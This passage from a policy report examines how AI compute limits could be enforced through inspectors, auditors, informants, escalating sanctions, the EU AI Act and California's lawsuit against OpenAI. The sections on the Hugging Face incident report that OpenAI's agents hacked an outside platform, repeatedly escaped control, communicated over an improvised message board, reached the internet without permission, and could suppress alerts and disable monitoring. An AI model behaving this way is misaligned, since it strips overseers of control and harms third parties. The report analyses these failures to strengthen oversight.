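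China may not accept American designs for a global body either. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that China wants to build alternative institutions for AI governance. If this led to two rival inspectorates, each could clear its own members and accuse the other's.

A treaty could give smaller members real power without slowing routine checks. They could supply a share of the inspectors, including some at American and Chinese sites. An inspected country could contest a finding before a panel that excluded both the accuser and the accused. A great power could still ignore the result, but it would have to ignore inspectors from countries with no stake in the rivalry between the United States and China.

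### Informants and companies abroad

The draft superintelligence treaty would let people report a secret cluster anonymously. It would also cancel any contract that forbade them to speak, and require member countries to offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have never been able to offer such protections, although Cold War governments often took in defectors. A 1949 US law allowed up to 100 a year to enter, with their families.

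These promises are weakest against a government that is running a secret project, which is when informants most need them. The draft forbids governments to punish informants, but such a government will call them traitors. The earlier calculation of an engineer's lost salary and shares hardly applies to someone who faces prison. Asylum helps only those who can leave, so an agency should get the informant's family out before it acts on the tip. The draft offers no reward, because a government might see that as paying its citizens to betray it. Paying for relocation and a new career would be easier to defend.

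Cloud providers can check foreign customers without diplomacy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider confirms the notice before supplying the chips. An American provider with data centres in Malaysia could then refuse a customer that American inspectors have no right to visit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes extending similar duties to chip sellers, who would check their buyers and record sales in a global registry.

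Such companies are useful against smugglers and private developers, but much less useful against their own governments. A Chinese provider that discovered a secret military training run could not safely report it abroad, and an American provider with defence contracts would be in a similar position. An international agency should treat their records as evidence about customers, and look for other evidence about the provider's home state.

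## Combining inspectors, auditors and informants

Inside its own borders, a government can send inspectors to data centres, assign supervisors to developers, license auditors, reward informants and sue, all at the same time. Some of these methods work better together than separately, but other combinations leave the agency weaker than before.

### How the methods help each other

Inspectors can use tips to choose which sites to visit. In the earlier calculation, inspecting a million chips on 140 sites required 840 random visits a year. Suppose three of the sites are in violation and one tip in ten is true. If the agency uses 30 of its visits to follow up tips, it should confirm about three violations, whereas 30 random visits would reach a site in violation only 0.6 times on average. With the remaining 810 visits, the agency would still detect 94.5% of random diversions within six months,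 down from 95%.

Random visits protect informants because a visit that follows a tip looks like any other. They also reach sites whose staff keep quiet, and provide a check on the auditors. If auditors report problems at 2% of sites and inspectors find them at 10% of the same sites, the auditors are missing or hiding problems.

Audits make tips easier to check, because the company has already committed itself to an answer. If an engineer says that a run used 104 million chip-hours and the company has certified 69 million, the agency knows which records to compare. A false certificate is also a second offence, and often easier to prove than the first.

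A combination detects less when its parts fail for the same reason. Suppose that during the over-limit run in the earlier example, supervisors have a 50% chance of noticing it, a visiting inspector 30% and an informant 20%. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices is 72%. But the supervisors and the visitor may both rely on the developer's job log. If 40% of violators forge the log well enough to deceive both, only informants can expose those violators, and the overall chance falls to 51%. A power sensor or a bank record might raise that chance, but a third official reading the same log would not.

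### Crowding out and false comfort

Audits can weaken the agency that is supposed to check them. Legislators who see auditors visiting every site may cut the number of official inspectors, and audit firms can hire the best of those who remain. After a few years, nobody at the agency may be able to tell a good audit from a bad one. The statute should therefore require a minimum number of repeat visits by official inspectors, and that minimum should rise with the number of audits.

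An audit can also reassure people about matters it never covered. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The reviewers received about 1,300 agent transcripts and wrote 91 pages on how the agents had worked together. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June, outside the review period. A reader who knew only that independent experts had investigated might assume they had also judged how OpenAI handled those signs.

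According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself thinks investigators need more access, including the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

Auditors may also discourage tips. An engineer who sees them in the building every week could reasonably assume they already know about a hidden run. Publishing the scope of each audit would help, because staff could then see if the auditors weren't checking compute.

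Lawsuits can reduce what a company tells its inspectors. A company that expects to be in court writes less down and lets its lawyers answer questions. As with embedded assessments, the remedy is to make incident reports compulsory. The agency can also reduce the penalty for companies that report promptly and completely.

### Escalating sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, is the best-known account of how an agency should respond to violations. It arranges the agency's responses in a pyramid. The agency starts at the base with advice and persuasion. If the company does not comply, the agency moves up to warnings, fines and prosecution, and at the top it can take away the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates.

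Ayres and Braithwaite reject both always punishing and always persuading. An agency that always punishes turns well-meaning companies into opponents that hide their problems and contest every demand. If it always persuades, some companies will pretend to cooperate and change nothing. Keeping a severe penalty in reserve allows the agency to be gentle at first, because the company knows what could follow.

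The pyramid also needs its middle steps. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost its developer $5 billion but also cut off millions of customers, so the developer expects the agency to do it in only one case in 1,000. The expected cost of that threat is $5 million, while a $50 million fine that the agency imposes half the time has an expected cost of $25 million.

For rules on compute and model access, the steps might look like this:

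| Violation | Response |
|---|---|
| A few wrong serial numbers in the chip register | Advice, and 30 days to correct them |
| The same errors at the next visit | A formal order, and more visits at the operator's expense |
| Unapproved users of a restricted model | A fine, and no new approvals until the developer repairs its controls |
| An over-limit run that the developer reports itself | A larger fine, and a pause on large training runs |
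| An over-limit run that managers concealed | Loss of the training permit, deletion of the model, and prosecution of those who falsified records |

The pyramid works when the agency can return and see whether the company has improved. It therefore works well for chip registers but poorly for concealed training runs. A developer that has finished its illegal model already has what it wanted, and one that hides violations skilfully will look cooperative. Cases of concealment should therefore go straight to the last row.

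Discretion also lets a captured agency stay at the base for years and call this persuasion while findings pile up, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. To prevent this, the agency should move up a step automatically when a company misses a deadline, unless a senior official gives written reasons for waiting.

### Giving outside groups a role

Ayres and Braithwaite worried that close cooperation between an agency and a company could turn into capture. They proposed "tripartism", in which a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, has the right to see all the information the agency sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute on the same terms as the agency. The agency can still be lenient when that works, but the third party's involvement makes it hard to do so as a favour to the company.

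The company might win over the outside group too, or the group might oppose every compromise. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the position contestable, so that a rival group can replace one that does the job badly.

For AI, the right to see everything causes the most trouble, because training logs and lists of approved users could leak from each group that had access to them. A workable version would give the group a list of every finding, with its deadline and the agency's decision, but without the secret evidence. One representative with a security clearance could read that evidence at the agency. If the agency missed a deadline, the group could ask a court to order a decision. Such a group could have forced the Commerce Department to explain its delay in blacklisting Megaspeed.

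### The EU's mixed system

The EU's AI Act combines more of these methods than any American law. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Model providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

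Article 91 of the Act lets the office demand documents from a provider. Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These steps resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The office can also begin with informal talks and make a provider's promises binding.

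Several groups outside the office can alert it to problems. Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two other channels: companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider, and insiders can report anonymously through a secure inbox that lets officials ask follow-up questions.

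A general complaints tool also exists, but it does not cover the duties of model providers or accept anonymous complaints. A campaign group that suspects a developer of hiding a risk therefore has no formal channel of its own. The scientific panel might take up the group's concern, but this arrangement falls far short of tripartism.

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. By the earlier formula, that fine would deter a violation worth $100 million if the chance of detection were above 17%. Help Net Security quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

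Staffing is a weakness. The Commission said in 2024 that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people, but many of them promote AI research and its use in industry. Stein and colleagues estimated that auditing alone would require hundreds of people.

### What the EU has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about model security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models' use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

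OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who received information requests from the EU AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office wrote to them about their models' attacks on outside organisations, after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents, because the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

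| Power or channel | Who can start it | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | AI Office | Two sets of requests in August |
| Evaluation of a model | AI Office | None |
| Formal alert | Scientific panel | None |
| Complaint about a model provider | Companies that build on the model | None |
| Anonymous report | Insiders | None |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Commission | None, but a spokesman mentioned the power in September |
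| Fine | Commission | None |

The spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Complaints and insiders' reports are confidential, so the office may have received some without outsiders knowing.

Four months is too short to judge the system, but so far the office has relied on what companies write about themselves. It can fine a provider for a misleading answer only if it finds out that the answer was misleading. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building secure facilities to test models itself.

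Even a good test of a model would not reveal how much compute went into it, and the office in Brussels still relies on the provider's figure for that. The managers of the over-limit run could therefore report the same false total that they entered in their own log.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face had already caused damage, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. It relies on two general laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so the state did not need a specific rule on AI testing.

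Much of the complaint's evidence comes from OpenAI. The complaint refers to the company's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 counts losses of control, and most of them may not have been attacks on anyone.

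The state got less when it demanded documents. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. The company also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

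Bonta also asked the public for information, when he announced the subpoena and again when he sued, but he offered no reward. Private enforcement moved faster than the state. A non-profit law group had already sued OpenAI over the same incident on 29 September (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records.

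Many private enforcers are harder to capture than one, but they all pursue incidents that are already public. Nobody would sue over a hidden training run until an insider or an inspector had found it.

California is asking for small penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. The court might count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

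Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may not see this account if the two sides settle before trial.

### What earlier inspection might have supplied

OpenAI had at least two warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the same message board, but the staff on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The main part of the attack began on 8 July. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

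A visiting chip inspector would probably have noticed nothing, since every chip was in place and doing authorised work. At the earlier rate of one visit every two months, the chance of a visit in the 11 days between the alert and the attack was also only 17%. Supervisors assigned to OpenAI could have helped if they had received its security alerts. If developers had been required to report such alerts within 72 hours, officials would have had eight days to ask why the test was still running.

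They might have accepted the staff's explanation, as nuclear officials did when they let the Davis-Besse plant keep running. But California would still have dated copies of the alerts, the reasons for continuing and a list of other incidents, all dating from before anyone expected a lawsuit. Its lawyers would depend less on what OpenAI has chosen to publish.

Inspection also requires a standard to inspect against. If OpenAI's permit had required it to stop any test in which a model reached the internet without permission, the court could ask whether staff had stopped the test in May. Without such a rule, California has to show that the attack was foreseeable, which OpenAI can contest for years.

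### A design for an invented country

Suppose a country has one million AI chips at 140 sites, five frontier developers and no inspectorate yet. As in the earlier examples, it limits the compute in each training run and restricts access to the most dangerous models.

The 840 visits in the table come from Grunewald's estimate, and the size of the supervision teams comes from the Federal Reserve. All the other figures are assumptions.

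| Unit | Basis for staffing | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspectors | 840 visits a year; each pair makes 100 | 17 |
| Repeat inspectors | Second visits after 20% of first visits, or 168 a year; each pair makes 100 | 4 |
| Supervisors | 15 to 20 for each of five developers | 75 to 100 |
| Tips office | 600 tips a year; one day to sort each and ten days to check the best 60; 200 working days per official | 6 |
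| Hidden-site unit | Analysts of sales records, power use and satellite images | 5 |
| Penalties unit | Lawyers and accountants who do not inspect | 10 |
| Total | | 117 to 142 |

With teams of 18, the supervisors would cost about $30 million a year at the salaries assumed earlier. The other 42 officials would cost $8.4 million at $200,000 each, and travel would add $1 million at $1,000 a visit. The total is about $40 million. A levy of half a cent per chip-hour would cover it, while a customer might pay $2 to rent the chip for that hour.

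Supervisors account for about three-quarters of the cost. If the legislature cut the budget by $10 million, the agency could reduce each team from 18 people to 12. Dismissing all 17 site inspectors instead would save only about $4 million, including their travel, and leave the agency with almost no way to detect missing chips.

The over-limit run shows how the units would work together. On day 50, an engineer tells the tips office that managers plan to continue the run after it reaches the legal limit on day 58, and gives a job number. The office asks the supervisors to request the planned end dates of all large jobs at all five developers, so that the request looks routine and does not expose the engineer. The replies arrive on day 53. If the developer admits that the job will end on day 87, the supervisors order the developer to stop the job on day 58. If the developer gives a false date,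 they can check the job on day 59 and send the case to the penalties unit.

If nobody sends a tip, the supervisors may still notice the overrun themselves. If the managers deceive them too, comparing logged work with payments should expose the run at the end of the quarter. By then the company will have its model, and the agency can only punish the violation.

### Licensed auditors in place of site inspectors

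The country could license private auditors to make the 840 visits. The agency would no longer need the 17 site inspectors, but it would keep the four repeat inspectors and add the 6 to 14 officials that Grunewald thinks are necessary to run an audit programme. It would therefore save only 3 to 11 posts out of more than 100.

Using auditors saves many more government staff in a country with ten million chips. Without auditors, the government would need 202 inspectors for first and repeat visits. With them, it would need 46 to 62 officials if the licensing office had to double in size. Licensing auditors is therefore hard to justify for a small country unless it cannot hire inspectors.

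Auditors may also detect less. Suppose that half of them would conceal a diversion, while officials always find and report one, an assumption that favors the officials. The table gives the chance of detecting a diversion within six months if repeat visits also come at random times.

| Who makes the 840 visits | Without repeat visits | With 168 official repeat visits |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 95% | 97% |
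| Auditors, with a new lottery for each visit | 78% | 88% |
| Auditors that sites choose and keep | 48% | 71% |

Assigning auditors by lottery helps because a dishonest operator cannot keep the same dishonest auditor for every visit. Repeat visits by officials help most where sites choose their own auditors, but they do not fully offset the harm of letting sites choose.

The country might get more value from using auditors inside the developers, where they could check who can use a restricted model. Skilled engineers must read approval files and server settings to do this, and an official can check their findings with a few test accounts.

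### Who leads and who checks

The last table lists a lead enforcer and a separate check for each task. It assumes the country uses its own officials for site visits and licensed auditors for model access.

| Task | Lead enforcer | Sign that the lead is failing | Check on the lead | Sign that the check is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Site inspectors | Second visits find errors that first visits missed | Repeat inspectors | They also miss errors that the agency has planted |
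| Classifying use | Supervisors at developers; cloud providers elsewhere | Work logged as customers' has no matching payments | A separate team that compares all five developers and uses power sensors | It gets all its data from the supervisors |
| Checking access | Licensed auditors, assigned by lottery | Clean reports on developers whose restricted models answer ordinary accounts | Officials with test accounts | Tests always pass while tips report access for sale |
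| Finding hidden sites | The hidden-site unit | Informants or journalists find sites that it missed | An outside auditor who compares chip sales with the register every year | The number of unexplained chips grows and nobody has to account for it |
| Imposing penalties | The penalties unit, subject to appeal in court | Confirmed violations pass the deadline without a decision | An inspector general, and an outside group that can go to court | Neither ever challenges a late or lenient decision |

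The agency can test the first row directly. With an operator's consent, it could swap the serial numbers on a few servers and see whether inspectors notice. If it plants 20 errors a year and inspectors find 16, their true detection rate for such errors is probably between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but narrower than any estimate based on real violations, which may be too few to count. The operator must not tell the inspectors, and the agency should plant errors at different sites each year, because inspectors who learn where the tests happen will look hardest there.
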